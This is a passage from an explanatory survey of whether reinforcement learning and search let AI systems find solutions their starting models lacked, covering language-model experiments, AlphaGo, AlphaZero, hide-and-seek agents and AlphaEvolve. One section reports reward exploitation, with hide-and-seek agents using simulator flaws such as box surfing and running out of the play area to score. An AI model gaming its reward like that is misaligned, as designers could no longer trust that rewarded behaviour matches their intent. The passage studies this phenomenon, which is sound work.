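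Reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of solutions a model produces. OLMo-3, an open model that had already had supervised and preference training, improved from 50.8% to 61.3% with one attempt during its reinforcement-learning stage. Its pass@64 rose from 78.4% to 82.8%, and its first calculations remained almost as varied as before. However, 64 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since in other experiments the original model often overtook the trained one only after a hundred or more.

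### Training too long on solved problems

Developers usually keep training a model on problems it already solves fairly often. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining when the score being targeted has little room to improve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. By the end, it solved 64% of its practice problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% near the start. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average single-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

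They argue that such a fall can hide real gains. On 976 problems from three benchmarks, the starting model failed 265 in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 38 of those at least once in 256 attempts, but it never solved 152 others that the starting model had solved. To judge how many gains were luck, they calculated how often all the successes on a problem would come after training if the success rate had not changed. This happens half the time with one success and about 3% of the time with five. Only three of the 38 gains had five or more successes, so the evidence for lasting gains on these problems is weak. There was more evidence for real losses, since the starting model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

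An experiment that changed the training gives their argument better support. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and the trained model's pass@256 was higher than the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO these problems contribute nothing to the update, but Chen and colleagues gave each failure a fixed penalty. The penalties make the sampled wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers 70% and 29% of the time and the right one 1%. If training lowers the first to 40% and the other two grow in proportion, the right answer rises to 2% without being sampled.

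A refined version of this method concentrated on problems with few or no successes. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model matched or exceeded the starting model on all four benchmarks. The largest improvement was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30 in a single training run.

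## Experiments in which reinforcement learning produces solutions the starting model lacked

Yue and colleagues mostly used school mathematics and ordinary programming, where their starting models could already solve many of the problems given enough attempts. Other researchers have invented tasks so that they know what the starting model lacks. The model may have all the parts of a solution but not have combined them, it may have no procedure that solves the task, or it may never have been trained on the subject matter.

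### Composing invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught an 8-billion-weight Meta model 25 functions that transform strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not infer what they did from their names.

One function removes adjacent repeated letters, and another appends the string's mirror image. Applied to "moss" in that order, they give "mos" and then "mossom". In the opposite order, they give "mossssom" and then "mosom". The model therefore has to infer the order of the functions as well as what each one does. A third function, which deletes vowels, would turn "mossom" into "mssm". Yuan and colleagues call a problem that nests three functions, as this one does, a Level 3 problem.

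The experimenters first used supervised training on single functions. The model wrote worked answers while it could see each function's code, and the experimenters then trained it on the correct answers with the code removed. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. The experimenters trained it on combinations of one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others, so memorising particular pairs would not have helped.

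| Second-stage training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Supervised training on its own correct Level 2 answers | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems also raised accuracy on Level 4 problems from about 1% to 15%, although no training problem nested more than two functions.

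The model's errors changed too. Before the second stage, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to Level 3 problems, for instance by working out only one function, and misread the nesting's structure in over a third. After reinforcement learning on Level 2, it ignored the nesting in none of them, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes within a single function. Another language model classified the errors, so the proportions are approximate, but the change is too large to be a classification mistake.

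The starting model must already have solved some Level 2 problems, or reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward. It may have solved some without combining functions. For example, removing adjacent repeats leaves "nar" unchanged, so a model that skipped that function would still get the right answer. Attempts that apply both functions succeed more often, which is enough for training to favour them.

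At Level 5, the trained model led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues regard this widening lead as clear evidence of a new skill, but the lead would also widen at first if training only made rare solutions less rare. If the success rate on every problem rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the lead would be 0.09 points with one attempt, 54 with 1,000 and 37 with 10,000. The change in errors is better evidence because it shows that the model handles nested functions differently.

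The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used. A copy of the model given supervised training on string functions and basic Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including nested functions raised it to 35%. Neither run included further Countdown training. A copy given reinforcement learning on nested functions but no supervised Countdown training failed completely.

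### When models do not learn to compose

Training a model on separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on individual mathematical skills. Their accuracy on each skill was often above 69%, but they usually failed on problems that required two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on composed tasks improves the individual skills more readily than practice on individual skills improves performance on composed tasks.

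*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case where even reinforcement learning on composed tasks failed. Each problem was a chain of calculations in which one result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately.

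The paper notes that this result appears to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' findings. A likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest combinations, some of which their model could already solve. A model that has never chained two calculations will hardly ever complete three in a row, so there may have been no successes to reward. If so, the two-part examples mattered because they made the first successes possible.

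*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69.4% of three-problem chains after reinforcement learning on pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are large improvements in reliability, but the models trained only on separate problems already solved many of the chains.

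### Missing patterns in Countdown

Every Countdown solution has a visible structure, such as A/B + C for both 12 ÷ 4 + 5 and 9 ÷ 3 + 1. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed this structure and four-number extensions such as A/(B + C) + D from a set of training puzzles. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on the remaining three- and four-number puzzles.

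The model learned to use the missing patterns, starting with the three-number one. The starting model could already write expressions with these patterns, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training therefore taught the model when to use patterns it could already write.

Removing the puzzles built from a pattern may not remove all practice with it, because a puzzle built from one pattern can sometimes be solved with another. For example, 4, 2 and 2 can make 4 either as 4 + 2 − 2 or as 4 ÷ 2 + 2. If puzzles like this stayed in the training set, the model could have been rewarded for using the removed pattern.

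Models trained on the full range of three- and four-number patterns also improved on longer puzzles. With 32 attempts, they solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles, depending on model size. But some combinations remained difficult. To write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which equals 24, a model has to commit to "8 ÷" before it has written the expression in brackets. When the smallest model gave an answer of this shape to a four-number puzzle, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% when it divided one pair of numbers by another. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to plan ahead.

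### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

In these experiments, nobody knew everything the starting model had seen in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that uncertainty by pretraining a small transformer entirely on generated sequences of letter replacements. For example, if one rule allows *ae* to contract to *c* and another allows *bc* to contract to *a*, the word *bae* contracts to *bc* and then to *a*. During pretraining, the model saw only one replacement at a time.

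The experimenters then rewarded the model for reducing a long word to a given letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as replacing *bae* with *a* directly. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500.

On the two hardest sets of problems, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, although they were harder than any used in that training.

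The first shortcuts appeared when the model wrote a replacement that no single rule allowed. Like mutations, many of these invalid replacements were useless, but some had the same effect as two or more valid steps. An attempt containing one could still earn the reward, which checked only the format and the final letter.

Reinforcement learning reduced the invalid replacements by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Suppose two attempts in a group of eight succeed, and an invalid replacement appears in one of the successes and four of the six failures. It is more common among the failures (67%) than the successes (50%), so GRPO makes it less likely. Supervised training on the successful attempts would copy it. When Abdulsalam and colleagues tried such training, most of the shortcuts it produced were invalid.

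Shortcuts still depended on the pretraining data, and became common only in models whose data often had several contractions in a row. One model's pretraining data had about as many contractions as a more successful model's, but fewer in succession, and it did much worse.

With a higher token limit, the starting model might have solved some of the hard problems one replacement at a time, so training may have given it a shorter way to solve them rather than the only way. But the limit was not its only difficulty, because it solved only 10 of 16 problems in 1,024 attempts on the easiest set, where this slow method fitted within the limit.

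Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first used supervised training to teach it to remove one component at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems on four increasingly difficult sets of 40, with 16 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of these problems, even with 1,024 attempts.

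One of the model's shortcuts replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. No training problem had required this shortcut, but the trained model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits. The identity probably appeared in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, so this case is weaker evidence of novelty than the letter experiment. It still shows that the model had learned more than a list of rewarded replacements.

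### A procedure that never worked

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that the starting model never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for it. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a robot if a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, appears anywhere on its tape. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

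Before training, one of the model's failed programs read the tape from the front and rejected the robot at the first mismatch. On the tape BRBRRR, it would match the first two colours, then reject the robot at the second B, although the target sequence BRRR starts there. After training, the model wrote a program that treated the second B as a possible new start and accepted the robot. The model had already described the right general approach before training, which was to build a machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched. But its program contained the wrong transitions. It also left out the keywords that declare each component's type, so part of what the model lacked was the syntax of the new language.

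The usual reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. Every attempt scored 0, so the model learned nothing. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This helped for about 100 steps before progress stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Partial credit can reward programs that are far from correct. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

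When the experimenters switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model could now learn from it. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly. The model eventually solved essentially all of the 100 test puzzles.

The model could have been learning during the long plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce one success every 13 steps on average. Each success makes the next one slightly more likely, so the rate can grow for a long time before the increase is noticeable. Reinserting earlier successful attempts into training made the rate rise sooner, which suggests that a shortage of successes had been slowing the learning.

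Partial credit did not help with every puzzle. In a harder family, the model never learned to write programs that put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape. The language lets a program remove colours only from the front and add them only at the back. To turn RRB into BRRRB, a program can add a yellow marker and then BR at the back, giving RRBYBR. It then moves colours from front to back until the marker comes first (YBRRRB), and removes the marker. A program that does only some of these steps leaves the colours in the wrong order and fails nearly every test. That may be why partial credit helped so little here, whereas Avida's rewards for simpler functions had supported useful intermediate programs.

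Sun and colleagues also tried a curriculum, in which the model practised on easier puzzles first. Practice on matching other colour patterns prepared the model to find BRRR, but practice on comparing binary numbers, which was about as difficult, did not. A curriculum therefore has to teach something that the harder task uses, and a developer may not know what that is.

### What the learned programs could handle

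In a second task, Sun and colleagues had the model write programs to predict the path of an object bouncing inside a polygon. They trained it separately on six variations, such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. The model sometimes succeeded before training, so training needed no partial credit.

| Test after training | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
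| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two variations combined | 60–70% |
| Special conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | near zero |

Success on combined variations had been near zero before training. In *OMEGA*, by contrast, separate practice rarely prepared models for combined problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often combine two features of a simulation by merging their code, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new strategy. The failure on repeating motion and the decline on harder problems fit this explanation. The model could reuse and rearrange the methods it had learned, but training on ordinary collisions did not prepare it for a different kind of problem.

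### Knowledge missing from pretraining

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their model's training data to learn how much prior exposure reinforcement learning needs. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or schools in a city.

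A problem might require the total number of schools in a city without specifying that this total includes elementary schools, high schools and medical schools. The model then has to identify which quantities make up the total, as well as add them.

The experimenters trained the model on many problems of up to 20 operations in one setting. In a second setting, they included only two-operation problems and varied the number of these problems. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations.

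Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the second setting when the model had no earlier exposure to it, or only 0.1%. With 1% exposure, the model learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. Pass@128 improved by up to 60 points. The model therefore needed some knowledge of the setting but did not need examples of long solutions in it.

The required amount is between 0.1% and 1% for this model and task, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere. Even 1% is a fair amount of text, about 100 million tokens if the experimenters measured it in tokens. A larger model might need less, or might learn the relevant facts from descriptions rather than worked problems.

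### Solutions supplied by a teacher

A developer can also supply the first correct solutions from outside the model. Cai and colleagues identified problems that their models could not solve, trained the models on a few solutions from a stronger teacher, and then used reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

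The teacher had supplied examples of the new methods, so the gain does not show that reward-based training discovered them. Wu and colleagues had already found that supplied solutions could raise pass@256 without reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may still have combined the teacher's methods with ones the model already knew. An experimenter could test this by training one copy of the model on the teacher's solutions alone and another on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. If the second copy solved problems that the first could not, using methods the teacher had never shown, that would be evidence of discovery. The two averages cannot distinguish these problems from ones the model solved by reusing the teacher's methods.

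### Would more attempts have found the solutions?

A sceptic can always object that the starting model would have solved these problems with enough attempts. How much weight this objection deserves depends on how thoroughly the experimenters searched:

| Experiment | Starting model's attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Level 5 | 1,024 per problem | About 25 points behind the trained model |
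| Park and colleagues, missing patterns | 512 times the training budget | Very rarely used them where needed |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, two hardest sets | 1,024 per problem | Solved none of 32 |
| Sun and colleagues, colour sequences | 128 per problem | Solved none |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 15–20 operations | 128 per problem | Solved almost none |
| Cai and colleagues, average over benchmarks | 256 per problem | 9.8 points behind the trained model |

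Yuan and colleagues' results are open to this objection, since their starting model solved some problems even at Levels 3 and 4. Park and colleagues' results are too, because "very rarely" still allows for occasional successes. Cai and colleagues' comparison at 256 attempts cannot rule out rare solutions either, although their model also had a teacher. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment, 128 attempts would usually have missed a solution that the starting model produced once in 1,000 attempts.

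Sun and colleagues' search was also fairly small. If the starting model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate could still have been about one in 4,300. At that rate, it would solve a puzzle about 98% of the time with 16,384 attempts, the largest number Wu and colleagues used.

But the failure of all-or-nothing training suggests that the true rate was lower. Each training step included 768 attempts, so a rate of one in 4,300 would have produced a success about every six steps. After the partial-credit stage, the model learned from all-or-nothing rewards even though its success rate had been below one in 10,000. If the starting model had succeeded more often than that, all-or-nothing training should eventually have worked without partial credit.

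Abdulsalam and colleagues have the strongest evidence that complete solutions were practically absent. Their 32,768 failed attempts imply an average success rate below about one in 11,000, and no shortcut appeared as a single step in the pretraining data. But the model must have had some small probability of writing those letters in that order, because otherwise reinforcement learning could never have sampled them.

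More attempts might therefore have turned up some solutions in all these experiments. But training made the starting model reliable on new problems, which sampling alone would not have done. In terms of the digit puzzle, the clearest successes lie between "rare" and "never combined". None shows that reward alone can supply a part the model completely lacks. Yuan and colleagues taught the individual functions beforehand, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found no transfer to a setting that was absent from pretraining.

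### When expansion appeared

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested one condition by varying the difficulty of the practice problems. They pretrained a model on problems with two to ten operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges. They counted a solution only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses cannot explain the results.

Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) on problems with two to ten operations, whichever range of problems was used for training, because the model already solved nearly all of them. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model occasionally solved, improved its performance on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were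 much too hard.

The experimenters also tried supervised training on problems with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning. With the same total computing budget, this combination scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Giving partial credit for correct intermediate steps also raised one-attempt success on those problems by four to five points.

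Reinforcement learning thus produced new solutions when the starting model still failed many problems but could already carry out the parts of a solution at least occasionally. The model also had to practise on problems that required the missing combination or procedure, and some attempts had to earn more reward than others. When ordinary sampling produced no higher-reward attempts, partial credit, related easier problems or a teacher's solutions sometimes got training started.

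## Unforeseen solutions in games, simulations and program search

In the experiments on language models, training could reward only what the model happened to write. Some well-known systems find good attempts in other ways, by looking ahead in a game, facing changing opponents, or having a language model edit earlier programs. Several of their solutions have surprised experts, including the systems' own designers.

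### AlphaGo and Move 37

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo narrows the search. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from human games, and it was right 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and policy-gradient training made moves from won games more likely. The copy beat the original in over 80% of their games. A third, the value network, learned from the copy's games to predict the winner from any position.

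To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates many continuations of the game, a method called tree search. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the human-trained network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries that move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network and a quick simulated game are used to estimate who will win. After these simulations, AlphaGo plays the move that the search tried most often.

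AlphaGo played Move 37, the move with the one-in-10,000 figure mentioned earlier, against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It went against conventional teaching, according to Google Arts & Culture. Sampling from a network that imitates people would hardly ever produce such a move, but tree search can reach it. In a common version of the rule, the bonus is

P × √T / (1 + n),

where P is the network's probability for the move, T is the number of simulations so far, and n is the number that tried this move. After 10,000 simulations, a move with a probability of 50% that has already had 9,000 of them gets a bonus of 0.006. An untried move with a probability of one in 10,000 gets 0.01. If the two are otherwise rated about equal, the search now tries the unlikely move, and it returns to that move if the results are good.

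Move 37 therefore had a low but nonzero probability under the network trained on human games. The search explored it, and a value network trained on self-play helped to identify it as a good move. Human players can also find moves this unlikely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same one-in-10,000 figure for Lee's Move 78, which helped him win the fourth game.

Silver and colleagues also found that the network trained on human games worked better inside the search than the stronger copy trained by reinforcement learning. They think this is because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the best one. Language models trained by reinforcement learning often lose variety in the same way, which makes search less effective because it needs alternatives to examine.

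### Learning from search instead of people

In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its single network started with random weights and produced both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner. For every move in its games against itself, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Training then adjusted the network to predict how often the search had tried each move and who won. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

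The search gives the network better moves to imitate than its own first choices. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, but the search finds that the third leads to a win and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. The target for that move is then 75%, and the push on its score is 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74. With the same starting probabilities, the policy gradient gave a correct answer a push of only 0.0099. The next search starts from the improved network, so it can explore better continuations and produce better targets again.

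This only works if the search can distinguish good moves from bad ones, which a random network cannot do. But the rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, so even random play produces correct information. Positions near the end are the easiest to evaluate, and the search can use those evaluations to assess earlier moves. AlphaGo Zero also added random noise to the network's move probabilities for the current position, so that any legal move could be tried.

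The designers supplied the rules, the search procedure and a network suited to a board, but no strategy. In terms of the digit puzzle, the starting network had neither F nor G, and gradient descent built both from targets the search computed.

### What AlphaZero knew about chess

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for ideas that strong human players lack. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they recorded the network's internal activations along the continuation the search chose and several it rejected. They then looked for candidate concepts in those activations. Each concept was a direction, involving as few units as possible, in which the chosen continuation always scored higher than the rejected ones,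 or always lower for plans that avoid something.

Each candidate concept had to pass two tests. In the first, an earlier version of the network was trained to reproduce AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concept, then tested on new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then calculated the main directions in which its activations varied for each set. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than an equal number from human games. The test removed another 27.1%. In one late layer, the activations had 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied.

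The novelty test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but not that no person has had the idea. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people already do this. The plan behind it, which allows a queen sacrifice several moves later for a long-term advantage, may be new.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and tried new puzzles:

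| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each person had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so this amounts to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before study and 24 afterwards. Nobody tried both rounds without studying in between, so easier puzzles in the second round may explain part of the improvement. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may also have become better at guessing its style. Still, the results suggest that people can learn at least some of these ideas from a few examples.

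### Opponents and physics in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI obtained unforeseen strategies without a tree search. They used a policy-gradient method to train simulated agents, starting from random weights, to play hide-and-seek. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if none of them was in view and lost one otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but received no direct reward for doing so. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare.

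| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

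Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, but the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets agents move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. OpenAI wrote that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

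The variation came from random choices among the agents' possible actions, while the opponents changed which actions worked. Climbing a ramp helps little against hiders in the open, but it becomes useful once they have built a shelter. Avida's designers had encouraged intermediate steps by rewarding simpler logic functions, but here the opponents' changing behaviour created the steps, so nobody had to list them in advance.

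Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, much as novelty search does. The agents moved the boxes a great deal when novelty was measured only by the boxes' locations, but much less when it was measured by everything the agents could observe. Competition did not require the designers to choose which differences mattered, but it did depend on their other choices. Fewer strategies appeared when the layouts varied less, and agents trained with small batches never progressed to locking the ramps. Baker and colleagues doubt that this environment would produce any strategy beyond the six.

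### Exploits are unforeseen solutions too

The same paper lists box surfing among the environment flaws that agents exploited. In another case, hiders ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. This kept them out of sight, which is what hiders were rewarded for. Under the published rules, an agent loses ten points for going too far outside the play area.

Training makes rewarded behaviour more common whether or not the designer wanted it, so the same process produces the shelters and the escapes. People call a result creative or an exploit depending on whether they like it, so the label doesn't show how far the solution was from the starting model's behaviour. Running away was one of the first things the hiders learned, so running out of the play area may have been easy to discover, whereas box surfing took about 380 million games to emerge.

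### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs with a language model whose weights stay fixed. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores the results. The starting program can be very crude. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It selects a program to improve from an archive, along with others that may offer useful ideas.

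2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and instructions.

3. A language model, one of two versions of Google's Gemini, proposes an edit by specifying which lines to replace and what to put there.

4. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.

5. Promising programs go into the archive for use in later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection and calls the edits mutations. These edits are much better informed than random copying errors because the language model has learned from a huge amount of existing code. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the language model may not account for the whole improvement.

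AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve's method works for matrices of complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers.

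Gradient descent contributed directly to this result. A method with 48 multiplications is a set of 2,304 coefficients, which specify what to add together before each multiplication and how to combine the products. The method is correct if the coefficients satisfy 4,096 equations, so gradient descent can search for suitable coefficients by reducing the errors in the equations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement says that the system was given a minimal code skeleton and designed much of a new gradient-based optimiser for this search. It changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss over 15 mutations, and the resulting program found the method.

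As in modular addition, people specified what a correct answer had to do, and gradient descent found the numbers. That optimisation needed the search over programs to succeed. Every technique in the optimiser may have been in the language model's training data, but the 48-multiplication method was apparently unknown.

Shmuel Winograd had already published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers using 48 multiplications. It relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which is generally false for matrices, so unlike AlphaEvolve's method, it cannot be applied again to the blocks of a larger matrix. Mathematicians soon improved AlphaEvolve's method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025) removes the need for complex multiplications, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4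 matrices* (2026) presents a version with smaller numerical errors.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. People also contribute more than the search loop suggests. Google DeepMind says that most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months finding constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions.

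### Updating the weights during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model can use earlier successes only through its prompts. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also trained their model on its attempts while it worked on a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses the open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, starting from programs or mathematical objects in an archive, and is then trained for one step. A run costs about $500.

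Because the aim is one excellent solution rather than a good average, training weights each attempt in proportion to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose 63 programs take 2,000 microseconds and one takes 1,900. If the slower programs each get a reward of 1, the faster one gets about 1.05, a difference that would have little effect under ordinary averaging. With β at 100, the faster program gets about three quarters of the total weight.

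The choice of which earlier result to build on follows a rule like AlphaGo's, with a bonus for results that the search has seldom used. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, using the same number of attempts:

| | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | GPU program, microseconds |
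|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 | – |
| Independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 | 5,390 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 | – |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 1,161 |

The Erdős problem is to find how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread, and the autocorrelation problems are to find bounds on how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. TTT-Discover set records on the Erdős problem and the first autocorrelation bound but not on the second. It also did not set a record in another GPU competition and only matched the best known results for packing circles.

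On the Erdős problem, independent attempts alone beat AlphaEvolve and achieved more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over it. A newer language model may therefore explain part of the apparent progress in search. On the GPU problem, however, none of the 25,600 independent attempts came close to the speed of TTT-Discover's program, so the starting model probably writes such a fast program from scratch less than once in 8,500 attempts. Still, the organisers of the competition judged that TTT-Discover's approach resembled the best human entries and was better executed. It combined more operations into single steps, which reduced the time spent moving data.

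These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weight updates. The independent attempts had neither training nor an archive. OpenEvolve had an archive, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts were cut off. Its lower scores on all three mathematical problems are consistent with a benefit from training, but some of the gap may come from those unfinished attempts.

Training may not have to change the model that writes the solutions. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes Guidance-TTT, which updates only a small model that suggests high-level changes. This design is based on the view that strategy is what most needs to be learned during the search.

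### What gradients and search contributed

| System | Where variation came from | What gradients did | What search or selection did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human-like move suggestions and look-ahead | Learned to suggest moves and predict winners | Tested moves that the network considered unlikely |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Look-ahead, random noise and self-play | Stored the results of each search in the network | Produced better moves to imitate |
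| Hide-and-seek | Random actions and changing opponents | Made rewarded actions more likely | No separate search |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix result | Language-model edits and different starting values | Trained the language model beforehand and found the coefficients | Chose which optimisers to develop |
| TTT-Discover | Language-model proposals | Shifted later proposals towards the best earlier ones | Chose which results to build on |

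The hide-and-seek experiment shows that policy gradients can take a network far beyond its random starting behaviour without a separate search, given opponents that keep changing the task and hundreds of millions of games. Search can find a solution to which the current network assigns almost no probability, but if the network is fixed, the next search starts from the same probabilities. In AlphaGo Zero, gradients changed those probabilities after each round of play, so a move that once took a long search to find could become one the network rated among the most probable before any search.

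## New mathematics from AI systems

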